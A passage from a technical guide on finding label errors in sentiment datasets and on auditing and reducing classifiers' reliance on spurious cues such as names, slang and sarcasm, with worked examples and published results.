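| Confident learning with FastText | 541 | 505 |
| Loss, one DeBERTa model | 896 | 639 |
| Loss, average of three DeBERTa models | 909 | 660 |

The choice of classifier mattered far more to this difference than the choice of rule. FastText is a much weaker model than DeBERTa and largely ignores word order. When Chong and colleagues applied confident learning to the three DeBERTa models, it flagged 316 IMDB reviews, almost exactly the 316 with the highest loss. Under either rule, 276 of the 316 failed the check. With two classes, ranking by loss and ranking by margin always give the same order, because both depend only on the probability of the recorded label. On Amazon, which had three classes, loss did somewhat better, with 291 failures in its top 381 against 260 for confident learning.

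Even with the better classifier, workers agreed on a replacement label for only 328 of the 909 failed IMDB reviews. The detector mostly flagged reviews that readers disagree about, so researchers who automatically replace every flagged label would be choosing between disputed labels for those reviews.

Even a weak classifier can expose obvious labelling errors. *Bad Labels* (2021), a blog post, describes training a simple model on GoEmotions, whose labels come from crowd workers, and reading the 20 most doubtful comments for several emotions. These included "Thanks. Nice input as always" without the label "gratitude", and several enthusiastic comments containing "love" without the label "love". The post gives no error rate. Some of those comments may carry another positive label, such as "admiration", in which case their sentiment would still be right. The post's examples are therefore less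 worrying for sentiment than those in the Surge AI audit, some of which had the wrong polarity.

### Learning history and influence

Other methods detect mislabelled examples from how a network learned each label. A training-dynamics map, also called dataset cartography, records the probability the network assigns to each text's given label after each pass through the training data. A text is easy to learn if this probability is high on average and varies little, ambiguous if it varies a lot, and hard to learn if it stays low throughout. Hard-to-learn texts are suspected of being mislabelled. The method needs only one network, trained for longer than usual, whereas confident learning with the data split into four parts needs four.

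In *Data filtering methods for training language models*, Shevchenko and Bruches (2026) compared the two methods on 49,123 Russian forum messages labelled as aggression, anxiety, neutral, positive or sarcasm. They removed the suspect messages, retrained the classifier and tested it on messages they had not filtered.

| Messages removed | Number | Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 after removing as many at random |
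|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.9353 | – |
| Flagged by confident learning | 1,841 | 0.9320 | 0.9325 |
| Flagged by the training-dynamics map | 4,558 | 0.9260 | 0.9237 |

Neither kind of cleaning helped, and the differences could be chance, since they are small and each figure comes from a single training run. Nobody checked the flagged messages by hand, and the test labels probably contain the same kinds of error as the training labels, so the experiment can't show which method found more mistakes. On a small dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, removing the 35% of examples that confident learning had flagged raised F1 by 0.013, but that is a difference of roughly four answers on about 290 test examples.

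**Influence methods** estimate how much each training example changed the network. A network can learn the label of an ordinary complaint from many similar reviews, but it can learn a wrong label only from the review that carries it. Training on a mislabelled review therefore has an unusually large effect on the loss for that same review, which is called high self-influence. Influence methods estimate this effect from the gradient, the list of adjustments to the network's parameters computed from the example. TracIn, a well-known version, adds up the estimates over copies of the network saved during training.

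The losses of a network that has fully memorised its labels are a poor guide to which labels are wrong. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* using AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. On small pictures with human labels, 40% of which were wrong, ranking by loss had an AUC of 0.98 after two passes through the data and 0.76 after 40. Researchers should therefore calculate losses early in training or out of sample, not from a finished network's own training texts.

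Li and colleagues also propose a detector for cases where only the finished network is available. It compares the pattern of an example's gradient (which parameters it would change most) with the average pattern for each class, ignoring the gradient's size. If switching the label improves the fit, the detector flags the example. On images, this restored the AUC to about 0.96.

The detector was much less effective on sentiment. The researchers randomly flipped 40% of the labels in SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, and trained two language models until they had learned the wrong labels. The detector's AUC was 0.66 for RoBERTa and 0.70 for DeBERTa, where 0.5 is chance. For RoBERTa, it flagged only 18% of the wrong labels on average, and about 29% of its flags were false alarms. For DeBERTa, the figures were 24% and about 17%. These are among the most recent published detection results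 for sentiment, but random flips are easier to distinguish from a pattern than human misreadings are, and detection would have been easier if training had stopped earlier.

### Language models as detectors

Researchers can also have a large language model label the texts, and then check the ones where its label differs from the recorded one. A model that hasn't trained on the dataset can't learn the workers' misreading of "sick" from the dataset's labels, an important advantage over every method above.

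*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* tested the approach with GPT-4, PaLM 2 and small versions of Mistral and Llama 3, each with four prompts. The researchers averaged the models' probabilities, and two of them, both experts, labelled the disputed examples without seeing the earlier answers. None of the datasets was about sentiment. Four were labelled for factual consistency: MNBM (summaries), BEGIN (dialogue), VitaminC (claims to be checked against evidence) and PAWS (pairs of similar sentences). A fifth, SummEval, has quality ratings of summaries.

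The share of disputed labels that were wrong varied widely between datasets. In BEGIN, the models disputed 34.4% of the labels and the experts found errors in 21.2%, while in PAWS the figures were 22.5% and 6.2%. The models' confidence helped to identify the errors, as over two-thirds of the recorded labels were wrong when the models' average probability for a different label was above 0.95. Current models would probably do better. The experts checked only disputed examples, so the study could not detect errors that the models shared with the annotators.

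Language models also have their own biases. A model biased towards the Greens, as in the Austrian experiment, will flag correct negative labels as errors on statements that name that party.

### When the detector has learned the mistake

In the 1,000 headphone reviews, workers marked 80 of the 100 positive "sick" reviews as negative. A classifier trained on those labels gives each "sick" review a probability of about 0.2 of being positive, so the 20 correct labels have a loss of 1.61 and the 80 wrong ones a loss of 0.22. If the classifier gives every other label a probability of 0.95, the 20 correct labels have the highest loss in the dataset and therefore look the most suspicious.

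Confident learning might miss all 80 mislabelled "sick" reviews. The threshold for "negative" would be 0.93, and these reviews reach only 0.80, so the method would leave them out of its table and report no errors.

If researchers trust the loss ranking and flip the 20 labels, the error rate rises from 8% to 10%. On a test set cleaned the same way, a classifier that treats "sick" as a complaint would score 100%, and one that handles the word correctly would score 90%.

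A shortcut causes the same problem even if every label is right. Suppose 95 of the 100 reviews that mention a certain director are positive, and the classifier has learned to treat the name as a sign of a positive review. Its largest losses fall on the five negative reviews. Deleting them removes the only evidence in the data that the director can make a bad film, and a classifier trained on the rest will rely on the name even more. In the experiment with planted actors' names, a detector based on GPT-2 would have flagged correctly labelled reviews in the same way.

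Sarcasm is vulnerable for the same reason. A classifier that relies on "thanks" will predict that "Thanks manager for putting me on the schedule for Sunday" is positive, so the correct negative label will look like an error. In the Russian forum data, 535 (29%) of the 1,841 messages that confident learning flagged were labelled sarcastic, although the dataset has five classes of roughly similar size. Shevchenko and Bruches attribute this to the subjective boundary between sarcasm and neutral. Without a manual check, nobody can tell how many of those messages were mislabelled and how many were sarcasm that the classifier had missed. Reasonable minority readings can also be flagged, because they can be hard for a network to learn.

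Chong and colleagues measured the effect of shared mistakes using tweets in which both experts and crowd workers had labelled each word's part of speech. Although the task isn't sentiment labelling, the errors are human. In one version of the data, they replaced 5% of the experts' labels, mostly with answers from individual workers who had disagreed with the experts. In the other, they used the crowd's majority label for every word, and 20% of those labels were wrong.

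| | Individual workers' errors | Crowd majority's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 5% | 20% |
| Wrong labels among the top-ranked words | 66% | 48% |
| Accuracy measured on the noisy test labels | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Accuracy measured after correcting the top-ranked labels | 92.9% | 88.5% |
| True accuracy after the correction | 93.0% | 82.0% |

The detector raised the share of errors among checked words 13-fold when the mistakes were individual workers' own, but only 2.3-fold when the crowd shared them, because the classifier had learned the shared mistakes and its predictions agreed with the wrong labels. After cleaning, the measured accuracy was almost exactly right for the data with individual mistakes, but still 6.5 points too high for the data with shared ones.

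*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports the same failure in a collection of 400,000 scanned documents. The labels contained frequent, systematic errors because nobody had properly defined the boundaries between categories. A model trained on them learned these errors and gave the wrong labels high confidence, so the researchers concluded that only human review could establish the error rate.

Chong and colleagues warn that cleaning a test set with one classifier gives that classifier an unfair advantage. Suppose classifiers A and B are both 90% accurate on 1,000 texts with two classes, and 50 of the texts are mislabelled. A predicts the wrong label for 20 of those 50, and B does so for a different 20, so both score 89%. Reviewers then check every text on which A disagrees with the label. They fix 30 wrong labels but miss the 20 that A also predicted. A now scores 92% and B scores 88%, although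 neither classifier has changed. Using several unrelated detectors reduces this bias, and reviewers can measure how much remains by checking a random sample of the undisputed texts.

### Relabel, keep the split or drop

Reviewers should look at flagged texts again without seeing the recorded label or the detector's suggestion, since either could sway them. The next step depends on their answers.

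Relabelling is appropriate when the reviewers agree on another label and can give a reason that fits the task's definition. For example, they should easily agree that "Broke in a week, I want my money back" is negative. Automatic relabelling is riskier, but it can work if the detector is accurate enough. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, flipping the training labels where the language models most confidently predicted a different label improved a classifier by up to 4%, and worked better than removing those examples. Flipping randomly chosen labels made the classifier worse.

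An example can keep a **soft label** if careful reviewers remain divided. If seven of ten workers, five original and five new, label "Well, they're headphones" negative and three label it neutral, the training label can be 0.7 negative and 0.3 neutral. These proportions should come from people rather than from the detector's probabilities. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the labels confident learning flagged in a set of small pictures did not match the ones people found uncertain, and it advises caution in substituting one for the other.

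Dropping a text makes sense when the labelling question can't be answered from it, for example because it is spam, is in the wrong language or is missing half its words. Dropping many examples helps mainly when a large share of the labels is wrong. On the pictures with 40% wrong human labels, Li and colleagues raised a network's accuracy from 72.1% to 89.1% by removing the flagged examples and retraining, while removing as many at random raised it only to 73.0%. The gain may be small when a classifier already scores well, as with the Russian forum messages.

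Dropping disputed texts from a test set makes the task easier. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 errors on IMDB's 25,000 test reviews, and 276 of them fall on the 552 reviews without a majority label. Deleting those reviews raises its score from 96.0% to 97.0% without any improvement in the classifier. It is better to keep them and report the score on them separately. Researchers should also publish the original labels next to the corrected ones, so others can check the changes.

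### A review plan for a limited budget

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 texts with one label each, and there is money for 3,000 more labels. A detector has flagged 400 texts. One sensible way to divide the budget is this:

| Texts to review | Number | New labels for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged texts | 400 | 3 | 1,200 |
| A random sample of unflagged texts | 300 | 3 | 900 |
| Other texts with slang, likely sarcasm, or names of people or parties | 200 | 3 | 600 |
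| Texts on which the three reviewers disagree | Up to 150 | 2 more | 300 |

Reviewers should receive the texts in a mixed order so that they can't guess which ones the detector flagged. Some reviewers need to know the slang and the community. If the budget is too small to review all the flagged texts, they can work down the list in batches and stop when a batch contains hardly more errors than the random sample.

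The random sample lets the researchers estimate the dataset's error rate. Suppose the reviewers find 200 wrong labels among the 400 flagged texts and 6 among the 300 unflagged ones. The sample's error rate of 2% implies about 192 wrong labels among all 9,600 unflagged texts, so the dataset has about 392 in total, or 3.9%, and the detector found only about half of them. However, six errors in 300 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.7% to 4.3% among unflagged texts, which puts the rate for the whole dataset between 2.7% and 6.1%. Even if the sample had contained no errors, the true rate among unflagged texts could be as high as 1%. The 200 texts with slang, sarcasm or names don't belong in this calculation, because the researchers chose them for being difficult.

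Before changing any labels, the researchers should check which words recur in the flagged texts and in the confirmed errors. If reviewers find that most of the flagged labels on texts mentioning one director are correct, the detector has probably learned the name as a shortcut, and its other flags on texts with that name should be given little weight. If several confirmed errors involve the same slang word, the researchers should recheck every text containing that word, including those the detector didn't flag. In the headphone data, a random sample of 100 reviews would contain about eight misread uses of "sick", enough for a reviewer who knows the slang to notice the pattern and search for the rest.

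## Testing for spurious cues and reducing reliance on them

Held-out accuracy seldom exposes a shortcut, so researchers have to look separately at texts where a cue, such as a director's name, conflicts with the sentiment, and write such texts if the dataset has too few. An audit has four steps:

1. List features that shouldn't affect the label, such as names, places, topics and writing styles.
2. For each feature, compare accuracy on texts where the feature and the label agree with accuracy on texts where they conflict.
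3. Swap the feature for a neutral alternative, leave the sentiment alone, and count the predictions that change.
4. Reverse the sentiment, leave everything else alone, and check that the predictions do change.

### A good score that hides a failure

Imagine a classifier that is 92% accurate on 10,000 held-out film reviews, of which 500 name a popular director.

| Reviews | Number | Classified correctly | Accuracy |
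|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, director named | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Negative, director named | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Positive, director not named | 4,750 | 4,370 | 92% |
| Negative, director not named | 4,750 | 4,370 | 92% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,201 | 92% |

Accuracy is 92% even on the 500 reviews that name the director, since nine in ten of them are positive. The problem appears only in the 50 negative ones, 60% of which the classifier labels positive, compared with 8% of negative reviews that don't name the director. Ravuru and Srivastava use this comparison to screen suspected cues. With 50 reviews the 60% estimate is rough (the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 72%), but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

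Wrong gold labels can explain part of such a gap, however. If 4% of the labels on the 500 reviews are flipped at random, 18 positive reviews move into the negative group and 2 negative ones move out. The group then has 66 reviews, 18 of them really positive, and a perfect classifier would score only 73% on it. In general, if a share *a* of the texts containing a cue truly have the label it suggests, and a share ρ of labels are flipped, the share of wrong labels among the apparent counterexamples is

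ρ*a* / (ρ*a* + (1 − ρ)(1 − *a*))

In the example, 27% of the labels in the conflicting group are wrong. If 99% of the reviews naming the director were positive, 80% would be wrong. Evaluators should therefore recheck the labels in this group before blaming the classifier, and doing so takes little work because the group is small.

The table also can't show that the name causes the errors. Critics may be gentler with a famous director's failures, which would make those reviews hard to classify whatever name they contained. Swapping the name can separate the two explanations. If accuracy on the 50 reviews rises from 40% to 90% with other directors' names, the classifier was relying on the name. If it stays at 40%, the reviews themselves are difficult. Testing several replacement names is better than testing one, because any single name may have its own associations.

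Ravuru and Srivastava's results on natural language inference show why the swap is worth doing. They tested ten cues that correlated with the labels and found that BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on one of the cues, even though it multiplied the odds of its label by ten.

A topic or writing style is harder to swap because it requires rewriting the text, which can accidentally change the sentiment. When Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 texts that a language model had rewritten, 94 kept their original label. That is good enough to detect a strong cue, but the rewriting itself could cause a difference of a few points.

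### Finding candidate cues

Guessing is a reasonable start, especially for names of people and parties. For a simple classifier, researchers can also read through the words with the largest weights, but that list mixes "spielberg" with "masterpiece". Wang and Culotta, in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, tried to sort such lists automatically by comparing similar sentences:

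1. Train a logistic regression and keep the words with large weights. This gave 366 words for 10,662 sentences from film reviews.
2. For each sentence containing one of these words, take up to five words on either side of it. Find the most similar context in a sentence that doesn't contain the word.
3. Subtract the second sentence's label from the first's, counting positive as 1 and negative as −1, and average the differences for each word.

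For example, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" came from a positive sentence, and its closest match, which has "rare" instead of "refreshing", came from a negative one. The difference is 2, which suggests that "refreshing" matters. A phrase about the direction of "spielberg" matched one about the direction of "kevin". Both sentences were positive, so the difference is 0.

Some genuine and spurious words had similar averages, so the average alone could not reliably separate them, but how closely the contexts matched also helped. Wang and Culotta therefore trained a second classifier on the averages, the match quality and several related measures, using 264 words that people had marked as genuine or spurious. Its AUC for ranking spurious words above genuine ones was 0.78 for film reviews and 0.66 for Kindle reviews. When it was trained on one kind of review and applied to the other, the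 AUCs were 0.74 and 0.70. These scores are high enough for ordering a list that a person will read, but not for deleting words automatically.

The method also assumes that the sentence labels are correct. If workers have marked "the bass is sick" as negative and "the bass is superb" as positive, the comparison will make "sick" look like a genuine negative word. Slang caused similar trouble for the people who marked the words. They agreed 96% of the time, and most of their disagreements came from differences in their knowledge of slang and abbreviations.

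**Attribution methods** work on any classifier and estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction. LIME, for example, repeatedly removes random words and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. Zhou and colleagues used another method, SHAP, on 100 of the Yelp reviews in which they had planted "honestly". For BERT, the planted word's average contribution was 1.58 towards five stars and 0.85 away from one star, while other words averaged close to zero. When they planted the word less often, its contribution towards five stars fell to 0.53.

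Eshuijs and colleagues developed Head-based Token Attribution from their finding that a few late attention heads in GPT-2 carry the effect of an actor's name. The method first selects the heads that most change the difference between the "positive" and "negative" scores. It then gives each token *i* the score

Σ *A*ᵢ *d*ᵢ

where the sum runs over the selected heads. *A*ᵢ is the attention a head pays to the token when computing the label, and *d*ᵢ is the amount by which the information at that token would move the score difference if the head attended to nothing else. If a head gives a name 0.6 of its attention and *d* is 2, that head adds 1.2 to the name's score.

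The researchers compared the method with LIME and with Integrated Gradients, which adds up the network's sensitivity to each token as the input changes from blank to the real text. They put either the planted name or a random name into 1,000 positive reviews and measured how well the scores distinguished the two. The new method and LIME ranked planted names above random ones about equally well, and both did better than Integrated Gradients. The new method left a wider gap between the two sets of scores, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off. It needs one run of the network per review, whereas LIME needed 3,000.

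In reviews without planted names, the method gave high scores to "4/10" but also to ordinary sentiment words such as "good". It can therefore show which words affect the label but not which of them are spurious. A full stop can also get a high score if GPT-2 has stored information about the whole sentence there. The evidence so far comes from one small model and one kind of cue.

Searching for single words misses some cues. In CivilComments, the ten words most strongly associated with toxicity were all insults, so the list missed all eight identity groups annotated in the dataset. Ravuru and Srivastava instead had a language model propose patterns as short rules that a program can run on every text. The rules that passed their statistical tests covered six of the eight groups. Such rules can't express a topic or a style, so someone still has to think of those cues.

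A model that classifies from a written instruction has no sentiment training set to search, so researchers have to guess the likely cues. They can still do the swaps and edits, because these need only the model's answers.

### Reversing the sentiment

Swapping a name in a review should leave a classifier's prediction unchanged, but reversing the review's sentiment should change it. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed that dataset creators edit some of their test examples just enough to change the correct label. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. For IMDB, researchers edited 488 reviews, in one case changing a "promising" premise to a "perfect" one and describing the jokes as hilarious.

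BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original test reviews to 84.2% on the edited ones. On a sample, people scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited reviews, so the edited reviews were not harder to understand. BERT classified both versions correctly in 77.8% of pairs. If it was about as accurate on the 488 originals in these pairs as on the whole test set, it must have given the same answer to both versions in nearly all the other pairs. A classifier would do this if it relied on something the editor had left in place.

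Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can reveal a failure but can't show that a classifier is sound, because nobody can write every possible edit. They also advise against looking at a model's output while editing, since that would fit the test to one model's weaknesses. For most of their datasets, each edit took one to three minutes.

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) used the same kind of edit for training. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to reverse the sentiment of 2,500 IMDB reviews without making unnecessary changes. Two workers edited each review, and each spent about five minutes and received 65 cents, so a pair cost roughly $1.30. The researchers rejected about 2% of the edited reviews and kept one version of each at random, which left 2,440 pairs. They trained on 1,707 pairs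 and tested on 488.

The edits are meant to cancel correlations between words and labels. Suppose "horror" occurs in 70 negative and 30 positive reviews. If the editors reverse the sentiment of each review but keep the word, the edited copies are 70 positive and 30 negative reviews. The combined set then has 100 reviews of each label containing "horror", so the word by itself no longer predicts the label.

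| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 original, 1,700 edited | 87.8% | 76.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

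The support vector machine, which used only word counts, did no better than chance on edited reviews after training on the originals. BERT's score dropped much less, perhaps because it had already learned word meanings from earlier training on general text. Adding edited reviews to the full set of 19,000 raised BERT's score on edited reviews by 5.6 points without lowering its score on the originals.

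Some of that gain may come from learning the editors' habits, since another BERT model could tell edited reviews from original ones 77% of the time. Accuracy on texts that nobody had edited is better evidence. With the training set held at 3,400 reviews, replacing half of the originals with edited versions raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets, and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. But this comparison holds the number of reviews constant, not the cost. Original IMDB reviews come with free labels, and Kaushik and colleagues did not report how a model trained on 19,000 of them performed on the Amazon, Twitter and Yelp texts.

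### When edited examples don't help

Cancellation can also remove genuine evidence of sentiment. If editors reverse all the adjectives but leave "I checked my watch twice" in place, that sentence becomes equally common in positive and negative reviews, and the classifier learns to ignore it.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, used a simple linear model to calculate when training with counterfactually edited examples increases error. They assumed that a spurious cue is as informative in training as all the genuine features together, but unrelated to the label at test time. In this model, training with the edits increases error if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the genuine signal.

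They found the same effect in natural language inference. RoBERTa models trained on edits that only inserted words were 79.3% accurate on other insertions but 55.0% accurate on edits that changed a negation. Models trained on the same number of ordinary examples were 74.9% and 69.3% accurate, respectively. Mixing several kinds of edit, without adding examples, improved the results on a different dataset.

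Edits can also strengthen an existing cue. Workers often reversed the meaning of a sentence with a word such as "not", which tied negation more closely to the label "contradiction". On examples where a negation did not mean contradiction, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. Sentiment editors could easily tie "not" to the negative label in a similar way if they used it for every positive review they turned negative.

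The benefit also shrank with more data and better models. Edited examples helped only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. With a fixed training set, they raised BERT's accuracy on the other dataset from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. Joshi and He did not test sentiment, where the losses may be smaller because editors can change obvious things like adjectives and ratings. Later work accepts the problem and mostly tries different ways of training on the same pairs. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) attributes the problem to models using only the edited words and adds constraints to counter this. *PairCFR* (2024) adds a loss that compares the originals with their edits.

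Language models have made these edits much easier to produce. *SALAD* (2025) describes using a simple prompt to have one reverse the sentiment of each training text. The quality of the edits still matters. In *Macro* (2026), examples written by one of the compared methods lowered accuracy on two multilingual datasets by 0.8% and 2.2%, and only the paper's own method raised accuracy on both. *Macro* keeps an edited text only if a model assigns it the intended label. In sentiment data, that filter would keep a mislabeled text if the model misread its sentiment in the same way as the editor.

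### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the feature | A list of words | Lower accuracy where the cue was right |
| Balance the data | Enough texts that contradict the cue | Discarded texts, or a search for more |
| Reweight groups | The cue and label of each text | A few texts get great influence, including mislabelled ones |
| Add edited examples | Editors or a good language model | Money, and new cues from the editing |
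| Disable attention heads | Access to the network's internals | Incomplete, and little tested |

**Removing words** is the simplest option. When Wang and Culotta removed the words they judged spurious, AUC rose by up to 20% on film-review sentences that contradicted the cues and by up to 30% on Kindle sentences. It fell by about 20% on sentences that agreed with the cues, and because these were more common, the overall score fell too. Removing the words is more worthwhile when the association is likely to change. A film site whose reviews will mention the same directors next month may prefer to keep them. Keeping only the words in a published sentiment lexicon did worse, partly because the lexicon lacked words like "typo", which is a complaint in a Kindle review. Removing the texts that contain a cue is cruder and may not be enough, as in the case of the Polish politicians' names.

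Balancing the 500 reviews that name the director means keeping all 50 negative ones and only 50 of the 450 positive ones. Discarding 400 of 10,000 reviews is a small loss for one name, but the losses add up over dozens of cues. Collecting 400 more negative reviews that name the director would be better, if they exist. Even then, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that a large network may memorise the few texts without a shortcut instead of learning the relevant features from them.

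Reweighting keeps all the texts and makes the rare combinations count for more. One version, deep feature reweighting, retrains only the network's last layer on balanced groups. On CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava used it to raise BERT's accuracy on its worst combination of toxicity label and identity group from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. They formed the groups using the automatically proposed rules, yet the result was about as good as an earlier one with hand-labelled groups (70.1%). On natural language inference, the method was no better than ordinary training. On IMDB, it changed accuracy from 92.1% to 91.9%. Little change was to be expected there, because the supposed spurious cues were words like "superb", which do express sentiment.

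**Disabling attention heads** requires no retraining. Eshuijs and colleagues switched off the heads that their attribution method had selected in GPT-2:

| Reviews | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, original name | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Positive, name planted in negative reviews | 62.9% | 81.4% |
| Negative, original name | 72.5% | 73.1% |
| Negative, name planted in positive reviews | 31.6% | 61.8% |

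Disabling attention heads almost eliminated the effect of the name planted in negative reviews, but the name planted in positive reviews still caused an 11-point drop. The researchers caution that later heads can compensate for disabled ones, and suggest more targeted changes to the network for complicated cases.

Switching to a larger model does not reliably fix the problem. On Yelp reviews with the planted "honestly", Zhou and colleagues found that reversing the pattern lowered the macro-F1 of Llama 2 from 0.51 to 0.47 for the 7-billion-parameter version and from 0.72 to 0.16 for the 13-billion-parameter version.

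They also tested causal rationalization, which tries to pick out the words that truly determine the label and classify from those alone. Its gap between matching and reversed patterns was smaller than BERT's in 11 of 12 tests, but often because it scored worse on the matching pattern. On reversed texts it beat plain BERT in only 6 of the 12. Accuracy on the conflicting texts and overall is therefore a better basis for comparing remedies than the gap.

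Sometimes the training data contain no counterexamples, as with the filtered restaurant reviews in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, where only positive reviews mentioned the ambiance. The researchers kept the 4,279 reviews that broke this pattern for testing. Reweighting cannot help in such cases, because the missing groups contain no examples to weight. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) proposes a remedy for fine-tuned language models that needs no new texts. The researchers add a sentence such as "Reviews about ambiance have higher sentiment than other reviews" to the prompt during training, and leave it out when they use the model. This is meant to teach the model to apply the cue only when the prompt mentions it. The method works only for cues that somebody has already found.

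### Giving more weight to misclassified texts

Some methods reduce reliance on spurious cues without identifying them first. "Just train twice" trains a classifier, finds the training texts it gets wrong, and trains again with extra weight on those texts. If the first classifier relies on the director's name to predict positive sentiment, its errors will include negative reviews that name the director, which are the most useful examples for correcting that reliance.

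The first classifier's errors will also include mislabelled texts. Suppose 300 of 10,000 training reviews have randomly flipped labels. The classifier's predictions differ from all 300 wrong labels and from 300 correct ones, including those of 30 negative reviews that name the director. If each of these 600 reviews then counts 20 times, the total weight is 9,400 + 12,000 = 21,400. The wrong labels make up 6,000 of that, so their share rises from 3% to 28%, and they outweigh the 30 useful reviews ten to one.

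Published results are consistent with this worry but don't isolate the cause. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT on one language inference dataset and tested it on another. When they trained the model twice, its accuracy on the second dataset fell from 80.1% to 75.4%, but they did not check whether wrong labels were responsible. Zhou and colleagues tested a related method that retrains only BERT's last layer. It uses the network's own predictions to identify poorly represented groups, then gives texts from those groups more weight. The method clearly narrowed the gap between matching and reversed patterns in only 6 of 12 tests.

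Balancing the groups can give mislabelled reviews extra weight even when the groups are known in advance. With 4% random label errors, the director's reviews divide into 434 labelled positive and 66 labelled negative. Balancing them makes each of the 66 count 6.6 times as much as a review labelled positive, including the 18 that are actually positive.

Label errors tied to a particular word can have the opposite effect. In the headphone data, a classifier that has learned to treat "sick" as a complaint misclassifies only the 20 correctly labelled "sick" reviews. If those 20 count 20 times each, they have a total weight of 400 against 80 for the mislabelled ones, and the second classifier learns that "sick" is praise. Extra weight on a misclassified text helps if its label is correct but does harm otherwise, so people have to read at least a sample of these texts before a program changes the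 weights.
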